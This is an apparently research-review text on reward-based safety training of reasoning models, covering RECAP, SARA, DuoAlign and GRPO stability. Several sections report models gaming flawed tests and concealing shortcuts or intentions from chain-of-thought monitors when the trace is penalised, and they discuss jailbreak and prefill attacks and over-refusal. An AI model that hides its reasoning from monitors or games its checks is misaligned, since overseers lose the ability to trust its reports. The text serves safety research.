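Neither method lowered the MATH-500 score when the mathematics prompts were missing. The other two models, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model and Qwen3-8B, stayed within 0.2 points of their starting scores. On AIME 2024, DAPO did worse than RECAP in one study and better in the other, so those differences are probably noise.

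On AIME 2025, RECAP lowered average accuracy by 2.5 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and by 1.2 for Qwen3-8B, and DAPO lowered it by slightly more. Each loss is at most about one problem out of 30. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* includes another rebuilt version of RECAP, also trained without mathematics, which changed scores on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro by less than 1.5 points. That version used LoRA and a single pass over 2,000 prompts, so training had less chance to lower the scores.

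Training on the model's own responses therefore seems to preserve most of its reasoning ability, as the experiments on forgetting would suggest. The mathematics prompts are probably not the main reason, but the extra practice they provide may explain why MATH-500 scores rose by two or three points in the joint training and by about one point or less without them. However, the two studies tested the models under different conditions, and nobody has trained the same model with and without the 3,000 problems while keeping everything else fixed.

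### What the model learns to recover from

Peng and colleagues tested RECAP against attackers who control part or all of the trace, or who restart the reasoning several times. The 8-billion-parameter RECAP model gave at least 97 per cent safe answers in each test, while the DAPO version gave between 69 and 80 per cent. Against several kinds of jailbreak not used in training, RECAP scored between 79 and 88 per cent and DAPO between 52 and 71, so more than a tenth of these attacks still succeeded against RECAP.

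The rebuilt versions helped less consistently. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, RECAP beat DAPO on WildJailbreak by about five points for each of the two DeepSeek models but scored 2.6 points lower for Qwen3-8B. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment*, training with prefixes did not make an 8-billion-parameter model's answers safer, and it helped a 14-billion-parameter model only when the test also used prefixes. Models that already refuse more reliably before this training may have less to gain. But Peng and colleagues report a ten-point gain on WildJailbreak for Qwen3-4B, so the details of training probably matter too.

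Zhang and colleagues argue that fixed prefixes from another model cover too few of the trained model's own mistakes, especially as those mistakes change during training. Their method, Self-ReSET, instead takes its prefixes from the model's own recent failures. A guard model finds where each trace from ordinary rollouts first becomes unsafe, and training restarts from that point with a reward for a safe answer.

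The comparison started each model from 500 tokens of its own unsafe reasoning. Qwen3-8B then gave a safe answer 43.4 per cent of the time after DAPO training, 40.6 per cent after RECAP and 83.0 per cent after Self-ReSET. For the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the figures were 22.0, 45.5 and 65.0 per cent. RECAP's training on flawed reasoning from other sources therefore helped the DeepSeek model recover from its own mistakes more often than DAPO did, but did not help Qwen3-8B do so. Self-ReSET also kept MATH-500 scores within about 0.3 points of the starting models' scores, again without using mathematics prompts in training.

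It is less clear that recovery happens in the reasoning. On WildJailbreak, with no prefix, Peng and colleagues found signs of self-reflection in 74.2 per cent of RECAP's traces and 43.9 per cent of DAPO's. Yet when an attacker supplied the entire trace and the RECAP model could write only the answer, 98.1 per cent of its answers were still safe. The model must therefore have learned, at least in part, to disregard an unsafe trace when it answers. A reward based only on the answer permits this. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* reports that many RECAP traces fail to reject the harmful request even when the answer is safe.

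## Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

After RECAP training, a model can still produce an unsafe trace before a safe answer. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* proposes a remedy called SARA (safety-aware reasoning alignment), in which the reward depends on the trace as well as the answer. SARA makes the visible reasoning safer but the answers somewhat less safe. The main objection is that a model rewarded for how its trace reads may learn to write a better trace without changing anything else, in which case developers would learn less from reading it.

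### How often the trace and the answer disagree

The researchers first measured the problem. For each response to a harmful prompt, a guard model judged whether the answer was safe. The trace counted as safe if it met either of two conditions:

- at least one sentence recognised the request as harmful and used that to refuse, stop or redirect;
- the guard model found the trace as a whole safe.

A separate language model checked the sentences one by one. A sentence that mentioned the danger but went on planning did not count. The deceptive safety alignment rate, or DSAR, is the share of responses in which the trace and the answer differ in safety:

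$$\text{DSAR} = \Pr\big[\,r(z) \neq s(a)\,\big],$$

where $r(z)$ is 1 for a safe trace and $s(a)$ is 1 for a safe answer, and both are otherwise 0.

The table gives DSAR in per cent for five models before extra safety training. In the prefilled tests, the trace began with a fixed sentence promising a detailed plan, followed by 100 tokens from the smallest DeepSeek model.

| Model | StrongReject | StrongReject, prefilled | SafeChain | SafeChain, prefilled |
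|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-8B | 5.8 | 37.4 | 20.8 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek 8B (Llama) | 23.6 | 28.8 | 22.4 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek 8B (Qwen3) | 2.6 | 33.2 | 15.0 | 34.4 |
| DeepSeek 14B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 20.2 | 22.0 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.0 | 1.6 | 5.8 | 10.8 |

DSAR measures only disagreement between the reasoning and the answer, although its name suggests intent. A model that drafts a harmful plan and then refuses has not deceived anyone who can read both parts. A low rate is not always good, because a model that openly plans harm and then gives a harmful answer scores zero. With prefilling, the 14-billion-parameter model's share of safe answers on StrongReject fell from 61.0 to 53.7 per cent, but its DSAR also fell slightly, so the paper's claim that DSAR rose for every model is wrong.

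DSAR also does not measure how much harmful text a trace contains. A trace passes if it has one safety-aware sentence, even if the model has already described a dangerous method.

The researchers attribute the disagreement to answer-only rewards. They compared the models' internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts just before the trace and just before the answer. In a two-dimensional projection, the distance between the centres of the two groups rose from 18.6 before the trace to 49.6 before the answer for the Llama-based model. But it rose even more for GPT-oss-20B, from 15.2 to 64.1, and that model's traces and answers hardly ever disagreed. A large increase in this distance therefore does not by itself produce inconsistent responses.

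### The SARA reward

For a harmful prompt, SARA combines three scores between 0 and 1. A guard model, Granite Guardian, rates the safety of the trace ($R_{\text{cot}}$) and of the answer ($R_{\text{ans}}$). The third score, $R_{\text{SA}}$, depends on how early the trace recognises the harm. If the trace has $N$ sentences, numbered from 0, and sentence $k^\star$ is the first safety-aware one, then

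$$R_{\text{SA}} = 1 - \frac{k^\star}{N}, \qquad R_{\text{harm}} = \tfrac12\, R_{\text{cot}}\, R_{\text{SA}} + \tfrac12\, R_{\text{ans}}.$$

If no sentence is safety-aware, $R_{\text{SA}}$ is 0.

Suppose the third sentence of a ten-sentence trace is the first safety-aware one. Because the numbering starts at 0, $k^\star = 2$ and $R_{\text{SA}} = 1 - 2/10 = 0.8$. With invented guard-model scores of 0.9 for the trace and 0.95 for the answer, the reward is $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.95 = 0.835$. Only the position of the first safety-aware sentence changes in the table.

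| First safety-aware sentence | $R_{\text{SA}}$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.925 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.835 |
| Tenth | 0.1 | 0.520 |
| None | 0 | 0.475 |

The easiest way for a model to earn the trace reward is to open every trace on a harmful prompt with a stock sentence such as "This request is harmful, so I should refuse." That sentence alone could earn the full reward. Adding text after the harm is recognised can also raise the score, since recognising it at the third sentence of thirty gives 0.93 instead of 0.8. The timing score therefore does not distinguish a model that has examined the request from one that has learned to repeat a stock sentence.

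SARA's reward adds a score for the reasoning trace to a score for the answer, although the paper describes it as enforcing consistency between them. A perfect trace followed by a harmful answer receives 0.5, the same as a harmful trace followed by a perfect answer. An answer-only reward would give the first response 0 and the second 1. SARA therefore gives the answer less weight, which may explain why its answers are slightly less safe.

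On harmless prompts, the reward depends only on the answer, not the trace. A language model rates the answer from 0 to 10 by how much it refuses, and the reward falls from 1 for a fully helpful answer to 0 for a complete refusal.

### What the trace reward changed

The researchers trained two DeepSeek models with DAPO and LoRA on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. Half of the prompts had misleading prefixes, as in RECAP. The researchers then changed only the reward for harmful prompts and retrained the 8-billion-parameter model based on Qwen3. The table gives percentages. "Aware traces" are traces with at least one safety-aware sentence.

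| Reward on harmful prompts | Aware traces, prefilled | Safe answers, prefilled | Aware traces, ordinary | Safe answers, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer safety only (RECAP) | 57.8 | 99.4 | 71.0 | 98.8 |
| Trace safety only | 64.2 | 99.4 | 65.4 | 97.4 |
| Early recognition only | 71.6 | 93.3 | 71.4 | 87.4 |
| Full SARA reward | 75.1 | 97.4 | 72.8 | 95.4 |

With prefilled StrongReject prompts, SARA raised the share of aware traces from 57.8 to 75.1 per cent but lowered the share of safe answers from 99.4 to 97.4 per cent. Across the 313 prompts, that is about 54 more aware traces and 6 more unsafe answers. The trade-off was worse on 500 ordinary SafeChain prompts, with 9 more aware traces and 17 more unsafe answers.

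Rewarding early recognition alone produced many safety-aware sentences but the least safe answers of the four. A model can evidently learn to write such sentences without reliably acting on them. Rewarding only the safety of the whole trace did better, and under prefilling the model's answers were as safe as those from the answer-only reward. This does not prove that safer reasoning caused the safer answers, because the algorithm applies one reward to every token in a rollout, which also makes a safe answer more likely when it follows a well-rated trace.

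The comparison is harder to interpret because the researchers generated the misleading prefixes for training and testing in the same way. In training runs without these prefixes, SARA produced aware traces for 89.0 per cent of the ordinary prompts, against 75.2 per cent for the answer-only reward. This is the best evidence that the trace reward changes ordinary reasoning. However, the same SARA model answered only 92.1 per cent of prefilled prompts safely, compared with 99.8 per cent for the answer-only model.

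The same language model checks sentences for the reward and judges which traces are aware, so training could have fitted SARA to that judge. The researchers therefore repeated the measurement with two judges not used in training. SARA's lead over RECAP on prefilled prompts was 15.3 points with one and 18.2 with the other, close to the original 17.3.

SARA had inconsistent effects on over-refusal. The 8-billion-parameter model answered 91.2 per cent of OR-Bench's hardest harmless prompts after SARA, compared with 67.6 before training and 67.0 after RECAP. The 14-billion-parameter model answered slightly fewer with SARA than with RECAP. Both models stayed within a point of their original scores on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, which is encouraging. However, the paper has no results for hard competition mathematics, which depends more on long reasoning, and the models were trained as lightly with SARA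 as with the paper's version of RECAP.

### DuoAlign: separate rewards for the trace and the answer

SARA gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a bad trace also counts against the safe answer that follows it. DuoAlign, introduced in *One Model, Two Modes*, avoids this by giving the trace and the answer separate advantages. The method trains models that read images as well as text and can run with thinking on or off.

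On harmful prompts, an unsafe answer receives $r = -1$ and a safe one receives $r = 0.6$. The trace reward is

$$r^z = \max\big(r - \lambda J,\, -1\big),$$

where $J$ is 1 if a judge finds the trace and answer together unsafe, and $\lambda$ is normally 1. A safe answer after an unsafe trace therefore earns 0.6 for the answer and $0.6 - 1 = -0.4$ for the trace.

For each prompt, the model writes four responses with thinking on and four with thinking off. The trainer takes each thinking response's reward, subtracts the average reward for the thinking responses, and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of all eight answer rewards. If the non-thinking responses score higher on average, it also adds half the difference between the thinking response's reward and the non-thinking average, divided by $\sigma$. It limits the result to the range from −3 to 3.

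Suppose all four non-thinking responses are safe. Two of the thinking responses are safe throughout, one has an unsafe trace and a safe answer, and one is unsafe throughout. Then $\sigma$ is 0.53 and, leaving aside a small correction for the whole batch and the weighting of the two modes, the advantages are:

| Thinking response | Advantage for trace tokens | Advantage for answer tokens |
|---|---|---|
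| Safe trace, safe answer | +1.23 | +0.76 |
| Unsafe trace, safe answer | −1.61 | +0.76 |
| Unsafe trace, unsafe answer | −3 | −3 |

Training makes the unsafe trace in the middle row less likely and the refusal after it more likely.

The researchers tested DuoAlign on USB-Hard, a set of 384 difficult harmful prompts with images, using a different judge from the one used in training. They report how often the trace and answer together were unsafe. Their figures for disagreement between the two modes also let us calculate how often the answer alone was unsafe with thinking on. All figures are percentages.

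| Model | Unsafe answers, before | Unsafe answers, after | Unsafe full output, before | Unsafe full output, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 54.8 | 25.0 | 54.6 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.3 | 20.9 | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 50.3 | 24.7 | 52.1 | 28.4 |

The full outputs became much safer, but safer answers account for nearly all of the improvement. The unsafe rate for full outputs was at most 1.8 points higher than for answers alone before training, and 1.0 to 4.0 points higher afterwards. These results do not show that the penalty removed harmful traces that accompanied safe answers. The researchers changed the form of the trace penalty in one experiment but report no run without it, so its separate effect is unknown.

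With DuoAlign, the average reasoning trace on harmless prompts was 100 to 130 per cent of its original length, whereas the supervised methods it was compared with shortened traces substantially. Average scores on five general tests changed by no more than 0.2 points with thinking on. The training data included 700 mathematics problems with images and 300 general instructions, which probably helped. The models also refused harmless prompts somewhat more often, and the share they answered in both modes fell by 4.9 to 7.6 points.

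### How a penalty can teach a model to conceal

The objection to trace rewards follows from how policy-gradient training works. For example, a programming task might have a flaw in its automatic tests that lets a model pass them without solving the problem. A judge reads the trace and subtracts 1 from the reward if it finds a statement that the model is exploiting the flaw.

| Rollout | Passes tests | Trace penalty | Reward | Advantage |
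|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | Yes | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Exploits the flaw and says so | Yes | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Exploits the flaw silently | Yes | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Tries honestly and fails | No | 0 | 0 | −1 |

GRPO reinforces a silent exploit as strongly as a real solution. On hard problems, silent exploits may be more common than real solutions, and the model will then learn mainly from the exploits.

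Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) observed this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a coding model with a penalty for "bad thoughts", which another language model detected. A moderate amount of this training made the model behave better, but with too much, the model hid its intentions and still exploited flaws at a significant rate. The SARA paper cites this work as evidence that reading traces can be an unreliable form of oversight, although its own method also puts training pressure on the trace.

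Google has since reported a similar result from a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while features of solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

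The vocabulary alone would have made the problem seem to have shrunk by more than half, but the model took 26 per cent more shortcuts. As a rough illustration, if it took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, the number it mentioned would have fallen by only a tenth, from about 89 to 80, while the number it took silently would have risen from 11 to 46.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning, and the vocabulary stayed roughly constant. That is good evidence that the penalty on the trace caused the change, but it was one small run and did not contribute to any released model. The result may also depend on the model family. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini models tend to do better than OpenAI's on CoTControl, a test of how well a model can control its chain of thought. A model with less control over its trace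 might be less able to leave things out.

SARA differs from these cases because its guard model gives harmful answers a low score, whereas the silent exploit in the programming example passes the tests. Hiding a harmful plan and then carrying it out would therefore earn a model little reward, unless the guard model misses the harm. The model is more likely to add a safety sentence to its trace regardless of what determines its answer, which would make the sentence poor evidence about the answer. It is unknown whether this habit would spread to tasks outside safety, where answers are harder to check.

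### Does the trace affect the outcome?

A trace reward makes more sense if the reasoning determines what the model does. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* tested this on four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would eventually refuse, based on the model's internal state at the first token of the trace. Its accuracy was 76 to 88 per cent, with refusals and compliance weighted equally. A classifier given only the first token's text did little better than chance.

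Differences in measurement may explain why this seems to conflict with the SARA paper's finding that models separate harmful and harmless prompts only weakly before they reason. The SARA paper compared average distances, and a trained classifier can use differences too small to show up in such an average. The classifier also predicted the model's decision, not whether the prompt was harmful.

The researchers then found that between 15 and 34 per cent of traces changed at some point from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards compliance, or the reverse. To measure the effect of a change, they cut the trace just before and just after it and sampled 100 answers from each version. Between 71 and 92 per cent of the changes had no statistically significant effect on how often the model refused. About three quarters came when at least 95 per cent of the answers already went the same way.

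The trace still affected answers in some cases. When a change of stance had a significant effect, it moved the answers in the expected direction 87 to 98 per cent of the time. Turning thinking on also changed the usual decision for 3 to 30 per cent of prompts, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. None of the four models became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. With thinking on, three complied more often and GPT-oss-20B refused more often.

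Existing training methods did not make the models deliberate more. ThinkSafe and STAIR, a method that combines structured safety reasoning with preference training, reduced the number of meaningful changes of stance, while supervised training on outside traces left it about the same. The prompts in this study were harder than usual and revealed more over-refusal than earlier tests. ThinkSafe reduced Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 86.9 to 30.9 per cent but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 6.0 to 44.6 per cent. Lee and colleagues had found that the larger models they trained with ThinkSafe refused at most 4.4 per cent of harmless requests.

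The study did not test SARA. The closest method it tested was RAPO, which uses pairs of traces to train a model to prefer the one whose safety analysis better fits the risk of the prompt. After RAPO training, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Think complied with far fewer harmful requests but refused many more harmless ones. The other two models complied with more harmful requests and refused more harmless ones. Training these models to prefer traces with suitable safety analysis was therefore not enough to make them better at deciding what to refuse.

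### When to reward the trace

If an open model's trace contains a working method for making a weapon, the user has the method regardless of what the answer contains. Anyone who releases such a model cannot hide its traces or monitor its use, so they lose little by making the traces less candid. A trace penalty is therefore easiest to justify for open models, especially one like DuoAlign's that targets harmful content. Rewarding a particular kind of sentence is riskier because the model can learn to produce it by rote.

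A company that runs its own model can show users only the answer, and it may rely on the trace to detect cheating or other misconduct. For such a company, a trace that leaves out misconduct could be a much bigger problem than harmful text that no user sees. OpenAI, for example, hides the trace from the judge when it rewards safe answers. The evidence from OpenAI and Google supports that choice, although both results concern shortcuts rather than refusals. *SAVeR²* instead uses a four-part reward that covers the trace.

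For the trained models, the SARA paper reports how often traces and answers disagree, but not which of the two was unsafe. This matters because a safe-looking trace before a harmful answer would mislead anyone monitoring the model. The paper gives that breakdown only for 100 responses from the original 14-billion-parameter model, of which the automatic judges found 13 with an unsafe trace and a safe answer and 5 with the reverse. On the 500 ordinary SafeChain prompts, the 8-billion-parameter SARA model gave 23 unsafe answers and had 18 disagreements, so at most 18 of the unsafe answers followed a trace that looked safe. With the answer-only reward, the model gave only 6 unsafe answers, so at most 6 could have followed such a trace.

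The paper also does not test whether a SARA model's reasoning influences its answers. Researchers could cut each trace just before and just after its first safety-aware sentence, sample many answers from both versions, and compare how often the model refuses. If the rates were the same, that would suggest the sentence does not affect how often the model refuses. Researchers could also repeat the analysis of internal representations, which the paper applies only to the original models, to see whether SARA changes what the model distinguishes before it starts to reason.

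Testing for concealment would require tasks outside refusal where the model can gain by misbehaving, such as programming problems with flawed tests. Researchers would count the shortcuts in the solutions and record the share that the model mentions in its trace, before and after SARA training. They would also need much longer runs. SARA makes a single pass over 2,000 prompts, or about 63 batches of 32, and in the experiments by Baker and colleagues concealment appeared only with heavier training.

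## Why safety training by reward stalls or collapses

Training can fail even with a well-designed reward. The reward may stop rising early, or it may rise for a while before the model's responses degenerate. For example, the model may begin to refuse every request, though including harmless prompts in training usually prevents this. Training can also fail because the prompts are too easy or too hard, or because the model's responses become too similar.

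### Choosing prompts by difficulty

Sun and colleagues compared two training runs in *SAVeR²*. With randomly chosen prompts, the reward failed to converge at any point in the run. With prompts of moderate difficulty, it rose and levelled off. They chose the prompts in four steps:

1. The model first goes through a short supervised warm-up on 100 examples. It then writes several responses to each candidate prompt.
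2. The graders that will supply the reward in training score these responses. If $\bar R_i$ is the average score for prompt $i$, its difficulty is $d_i = 1-\bar R_i$. This assumes that scores run from 0 to 1.
3. The researchers discard the easiest tenth of the prompts.
4. They draw from the rest with probabilities proportional to

$$w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(d_i-d^*)^2}{2s^2}\right),$$

where $d^*$ is the target difficulty. By default, $d^*$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the remaining difficulties.

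Suppose the remaining prompts have a mean difficulty of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A prompt with difficulty 0.4 gets a weight of 1, one at 0.6 gets 0.61, and one at 0.8 gets 0.14. Hard prompts therefore become rarer but do not disappear. The difficulty scores come from the model about to be trained, so the same prompt can be moderate for a small model and too easy for a large one.

Sun and colleagues describe the selected prompts as sharply peaked around the target, but the default weights favor prompts near the target only fairly mildly. It is surprising that such mild selection would determine whether training converges. The failed run could have been partly bad luck, since the evidence is one pair of training curves with no repeated runs. The paper also gives no benchmark scores for the model trained on random prompts, and its results tables have no error bars, although Sun and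 colleagues state in the checklist that they report them.

The warm-up also helped. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average reward after 20 steps was 0.75 with the warm-up and 0.42 without it. After 100 steps, the figures were 0.89 and 0.72.

### Groups with no training signal

Sun and colleagues discard easy prompts because GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all get the same reward. If each rollout is safe with probability $p$ and the reward is 0 or 1, the chance that all $G$ rollouts get the same reward is

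$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

The table gives this chance in per cent.

| Chance that a rollout is safe | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5 | 0.8 | 0.003 |
| 80% | 41 | 17 | 3 |
| 95% | 81 | 66 | 44 |
| 99% | 96 | 92 | 85 |

With eight rollouts per group and a model that is safe 95 per cent of the time, about two thirds of the groups contain only safe responses and so provide no signal. This share grows as the model becomes safer.

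This is common in other kinds of training. In a mathematics run with eight rollouts, *EP-GRPO* (2026) found groups with identical rewards in 53.6 per cent of steps early in training and 61.8 per cent late. A group also gives no signal when all its answers are wrong. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85 per cent of groups gave no signal at the worst point of training, when nearly all answers were wrong.

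Safety training provides some evidence too. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), GRPO learned nothing from 30 prompts but did learn from 1,000. Each of the 30 prompts came up about 80 times, so the model may soon have handled most of them perfectly. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the paper does not report how many groups were uniform and the larger set is also more varied.

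*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) observed the loss of signal directly in safety training. Its method prioritizes groups with large differences in reward and, when all the rewards in a group are equal, trains the model on a safe reference response. The reference response should help most when every rollout is unsafe, because GRPO alone cannot reinforce a refusal that the model never writes.

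The probabilities in the table apply only to rewards of 0 or 1. Sun and colleagues use graded scores, so exact ties should be less common in their groups. But GRPO can turn tiny score differences between nearly identical refusals into large advantages, so easy prompts may add noise to the updates. Such noise would explain a failure to converge better than a lack of signal would.

A model may also forget how to answer prompts that give no training signal while it trains on others. Liao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MCPO*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with 16 rollouts per problem. Problems that the model answered correctly in all 16 rollouts grew to about a quarter of each batch. One step later, its accuracy on those problems averaged about 95 per cent. They propose a KL penalty that applies only to these problems and only when the model has moved beyond a set margin.

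Part of this drop is probably a selection effect. A model with a true success rate of 95 per cent on a problem will get all 16 answers right 44 per cent of the time, and its next 16 will probably include a mistake even if the model has not changed. It is an open question whether well-learned refusals slip in the same way during safety training.

### DAPO's two remedies

*DAPO* (2025) changes GRPO in several ways, two of which address these problems. One is dynamic sampling, in which the trainer discards every group whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples more prompts until the batch is full. Every group in the batch then provides a training signal.

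Discarding groups whose rollouts all get the same reward takes more computing as the model improves. With eight rollouts per group, the trainer has to sample about three groups for each one it keeps when the model is safe 95 per cent of the time, and about 13 when it is safe 99 per cent of the time. Choosing prompts by difficulty before training avoids much of this extra sampling, but the difficulty scores become outdated as the model learns. With graded rewards, a filter that removes only exact ties would let through groups with nearly identical rewards.

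The other remedy is asymmetric clipping. With ordinary clipping at 20 per cent, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the incentive to raise it disappears, while a token with probability 0.9 can rise to 1. The limit therefore mainly restricts rare tokens, which may begin a better line of reasoning. DAPO raises the upper limit and leaves the lower one unchanged. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) allows increases of 28 per cent and decreases of 20 per cent in its safety training, so the token at 0.01 can reach 0.0128.

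Asymmetric clipping has little effect if the trainer uses each batch for only one update, as Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *STARE*. The trainer calculates that update before the probabilities have changed, so there is nothing to clip.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) reports that DAPO is more stable and more accurate than GRPO on tasks that have correct answers. In the safety training by Peng and colleagues, DAPO did not reduce over-refusal compared with GRPO.

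### Entropy collapse

During reinforcement learning, token entropy often falls until the model writes almost the same response every time. Researchers call this entropy collapse and usually track it by averaging the entropy over all tokens in a batch. Entropy collapse also worsens the shortage of training signal, because near-identical responses tend to get identical rewards.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Exploration via Unified Entropy Control for Reinforcement Learning*, explain the cause with a result from earlier work. For a small update of size $\eta$, the change in entropy is approximately

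$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log \pi(a\mid s),\,A(s,a)\big),$$

where $s$ is the text so far, $a$ is a possible next token and $A$ is its advantage. Entropy falls when the tokens that the model already prefers are also the ones with higher advantages.

Suppose the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Under a formula from Luo and colleagues, reinforcing the likely token lowers entropy at a rate of 0.089, and reinforcing the unlikely one raises it at a rate of 0.355, four times as fast. But the model also writes the likely token four times as often, so the two effects cancel exactly if both tokens have the same advantage. Luo and colleagues prove that this holds for any set of probabilities. Collapse therefore requires likely tokens to earn higher rewards, and not just to dominate the training text, which is the factor they emphasise.

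For safety training, this suggests that entropy might rise before it falls. If a model complies with most harmful requests at first, refusals are unlikely, and rewarding them makes its behaviour more varied. Once it refuses most of the time, further rewards for refusing make its behaviour less varied.

STARE, proposed by Luo and colleagues, gives 10 per cent more weight to the least expected tenth of tokens in above-average rollouts, but only while average entropy is below 0.3 nats (0.43 bits). They tested it against GRPO with dynamic sampling and no KL penalty on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The GRPO baseline's entropy fell almost to zero within 1,000 steps, and its accuracy stopped improving. STARE kept entropy near the target for 5,000 steps and raised the AIME 2024 score from 37.1 to 44.2 per cent. Without the entropy threshold, a weight of 2 or more made training diverge.

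Wang, Wei and colleagues instead add variety only for problems where every rollout is wrong. They sample these problems again at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and keep the successful responses. They later train on successful responses again, which lowers entropy. On a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the method scored 28.5 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 25.8 for GRPO. Raising the temperature for all prompts is less effective. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that this delays entropy collapse but does not prevent it.

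Entropy is not a reliable measure of whether training is going well, though. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one method drove entropy close to zero early on, but its 7-billion-parameter model solved 71.0 per cent of MATH-500. Another run used Clip-Cov, which limits updates on the tokens that contribute most to entropy collapse (*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, 2025). Its accuracy fell from 60.8 to 0.2 per cent within 400 steps and never recovered. The responses had grown until they hit the length limit, so almost none contained a final answer. Nearly every rollout failed, which left little signal to reverse the decline.

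These entropy experiments used mathematics and related reasoning tasks, so the remedies may not suit safety training. Low entropy is less of a problem for refusals, where a model does not need many different solutions. Jia and colleagues found that their safest model was also the most certain at words such as "wait" when handling harmful requests. Raising the entropy of an entire batch could make unsafe responses more common. Safety runs are also much shorter, so entropy may have less time to collapse. Sun and colleagues, for example, trained their smaller models for at most 160 steps.

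### Published training settings

Published recipes for safety training use quite different settings. The table includes *DeepSeekMath* for comparison.

| Method | KL coefficient | Rollouts per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| TARS | 0.001 | 8 |
| SAVeR², models up to 14 billion parameters | 0.001 | 4 |
| SAVeR², 671-billion-parameter model | 0.01 | 4 |
| Verification training, then GRPO (Zhang, Chen and colleagues) | None | 8 |
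| RECAP | None | 16 |
| *DeepSeekMath* (mathematics) | 0.04 | 64 |

Sun and colleagues use a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, five times that of Zhang, Chen and colleagues. In safety training for models that read images, developers have used eight rollouts, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a KL coefficient of 0.01.

These recipes also differ in their models, prompts and rewards, so the table cannot show which settings are best. It does show that a run can be stable without a KL penalty. The coefficient of 0.001 in TARS is a fortieth of the one in *DeepSeekMath*, so its penalty may have had little effect. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* applies the penalty only to harmless prompts. This is a sensible compromise, because it preserves the model's ordinary behaviour without discouraging changes to its unsafe responses.

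Few of these studies repeat their training runs. Peng and colleagues averaged some of RECAP's results over three random seeds, but Sun and colleagues and Zhang, Chen and colleagues give one result per setting and mention no repeats. Luo and colleagues tested each AIME problem 32 times, which reduces the effect of random variation in the model's answers but not of variation between training runs.

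### Learning to judge answers before reinforcement learning

Zhang, Chen and colleagues changed the model's starting point instead of the algorithm. They noticed that models trained to give safe answers were often poor at judging whether an answer was safe. Their method, Safety Internal, therefore trains a model to judge its own answers before any reinforcement learning.

The model writes eight responses to each prompt. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet then explains whether each response breaks any of a list of safety rules and gives a verdict. For harmful prompts, the researchers keep one safe and one unsafe response and drop any prompt that did not produce both, which also selects prompts by difficulty. The model then trains on about 6,000 examples to reproduce the explanations and verdicts, but never trains on how to respond to a harmful request.

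Even so, this training alone made the models' answers safer. On WildJailbreak, the attack success rate for the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell from 44.4 to 6.8 per cent, compared with 18.4 per cent after training on STAR-1. Without the explanations, the rate after this training was 22.4 per cent.

The researchers then applied GRPO with the same settings to models with different starting points. The training data combined safety prompts with 3,000 mathematics problems. The middle columns of the table give attack success rates. H-CoT is an attack that gives the model reasoning in favour of complying. In the AIME 2024 column, a problem counts as solved if any of 16 attempts was right. All figures are percentages.

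| Model and starting point | Fortress | WildJailbreak | H-CoT | XSTest, answered | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 21.4 | 12.4 | 96 | 93.6 | 80.0 |
| 7B, STAR-1 | 17.0 | 8.8 | 98 | 89.6 | 80.0 |
| 7B, Safety Internal | 11.0 | 3.2 | 64 | 94.3 | 83.3 |
| 8B, original | 14.8 | 6.0 | 94 | 98.8 | 66.7 |
| 8B, STAR-1 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 78 | 93.6 | 60.0 |
| 8B, Safety Internal | 2.8 | 1.2 | 38 | 98.4 | 60.0 |
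| 14B, original | 12.2 | 4.4 | 96 | 99.2 | 80.0 |
| 14B, STAR-1 | 7.8 | 3.6 | 98 | 96.0 | 80.0 |
| 14B, Safety Internal | 5.2 | 0.4 | 62 | 99.2 | 80.0 |

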